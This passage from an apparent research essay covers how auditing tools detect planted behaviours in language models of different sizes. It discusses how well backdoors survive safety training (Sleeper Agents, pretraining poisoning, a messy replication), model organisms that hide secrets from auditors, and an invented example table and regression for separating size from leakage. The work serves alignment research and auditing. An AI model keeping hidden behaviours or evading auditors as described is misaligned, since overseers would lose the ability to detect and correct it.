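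Part of such an increase could still arise because more of the larger models have the planted behaviour. An adapter for Qwen3 14B, trained on five kinds of behaviour, correctly described AuditBench's behaviours only 10% of the time, and training on more kinds did not improve this. Some of the models it was tested on may not have had the planted behaviour, since several of AuditBench's Qwen models failed Kane and colleagues' screening.

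#### Whether the secret survives

Planting a behaviour may be about equally easy at every model size. Anthropic trained 72 models on data that included a fixed number of documents linking a trigger phrase to an unwanted response. The planting worked about equally well in small and large models, although the larger ones had seen far more ordinary text.

Larger models may retain planted behaviour better during later training. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), safety training failed to remove planted behaviours, and the largest models retained them best. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviour planted at the start of training, in models including ones with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The proposed explanation is that larger models are better at retaining rare associations.

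*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the 2024 experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether the behaviour survived further training depended on the model, the algorithm used to train it, and whether the training examples included reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original experiment. Sometimes the behaviour disappeared early in the further training and then returned. The researchers conclude that results from model organisms are sensitive to many choices unrelated to the question under study, so a difference between one small model and one large one could easily come from such a choice rather than from size.

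If small models do lose planted behaviours more easily, they will sometimes appear to be hiding secrets they no longer have. A secret can also be weak in a small model from the start, as it was in the eight-billion-parameter encoded-instruction model.

### Separating size from secret-keeping

An auditing tool may succeed less often on larger models because they leak less, or because the tool itself works less well on them. To tell which, researchers need models of several sizes, including some at each size that leak their secrets and some that don't. The invented example below uses two tools and ten model organisms at each of three sizes.

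| | 2B | 14B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky models out of ten | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tool A, leaky models | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tool A, models that keep the secret | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tool A, all ten models | 68% | 50% | 32% |
| Tool B, leaky models | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Tool B, models that keep the secret | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Tool B, all ten models | 63% | 50% | 37% |

Among models that keep their secrets equally well, size makes no difference to tool A, and tool B works better on larger models. Both tools' averages fall with size only because fewer of the larger models leak. If the numbers of leaky models were reversed, with two at 2B and eight at 70B, tool A's average would rise with size, from 32% to 68%.

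With real data, the models won't fall neatly into two groups, so researchers could fit a curve. With S for the tool's success rate and L for the share of audits with a leak, as before, and n for the number of parameters, a simple version is

log(S / (1 − S)) = α + β·log(n) + γ·L + δ·L·log(n)

For models that never leak, L is zero, and β alone describes how success changes with size. The coefficient γ reflects how much leakage helps the auditor, and δ describes how that help changes with size. If every small model in the sample leaks and no large one does, no statistical method can separate β from γ, so the design needs both leaking and non-leaking models at each size.

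Sheshadri and colleagues already vary how well their models resist direct questions, so AuditBench could supply the secret-keeping half of this design. But the same secrecy training may work at one model size and fail at another, so researchers should group models by how much they leak in practice, not by the training they received. Some combinations of size and secrecy may be unattainable. If no training method gets a two-billion-parameter model to keep its secret, that would be good evidence for the limited-capacity explanation, but researchers could then measure the size trend for well-kept secrets only in larger models.

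#### Conditions for extrapolating

Researchers also have to confirm that the model has the secret at each size, as Lamerton and Roger did. Otherwise, a tool that fails on a small model without a secret will seem to improve when it is used on a larger model that has one. Wang and colleagues propose comparing every model organism with its own base model to check that the organism reliably shows the behaviour and has kept its general abilities.

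The auditor's effort must also be equal, with the same auditor, the same number of questions and attempts, and the same time spent choosing the layer or steering strength at every model size. Holtzman and West's default set-up doesn't meet this condition, because the reader becomes more capable along with the writer.

The number of separately trained models matters more than the number of replies from each. Lamerton and Roger's main comparison has one model per size, so a difference between sizes could be due to chance variation in training. A larger study might use the 11 AuditBench behaviours that an agent doesn't reliably find through plain conversation, at three sizes and three levels of secret-keeping. That would take 99 models, less than twice the number in AuditBench's main set.

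Even a trend that meets these conditions may not continue beyond the largest model tested. To check, an auditor can leave out the largest size, predict the tool's success on it from the smaller ones, and only then run the audit. Such predictions can fail badly. In Holtzman and West's results, someone who had tested only the Llama models with three and eight billion parameters would have wrongly expected no leakage at 70 billion. Extending the rise between the two smaller Gemma models would have led them to wrongly expect more leakage at 27 billion than at 12 billion.

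A prediction for a new model also requires that model's value of L. Nobody can measure L when the secret is unknown, because the judge has to know what to look for in the transcripts. The cautious choice is to assume that the model doesn't leak and to extrapolate only from the model organisms that kept their secrets.
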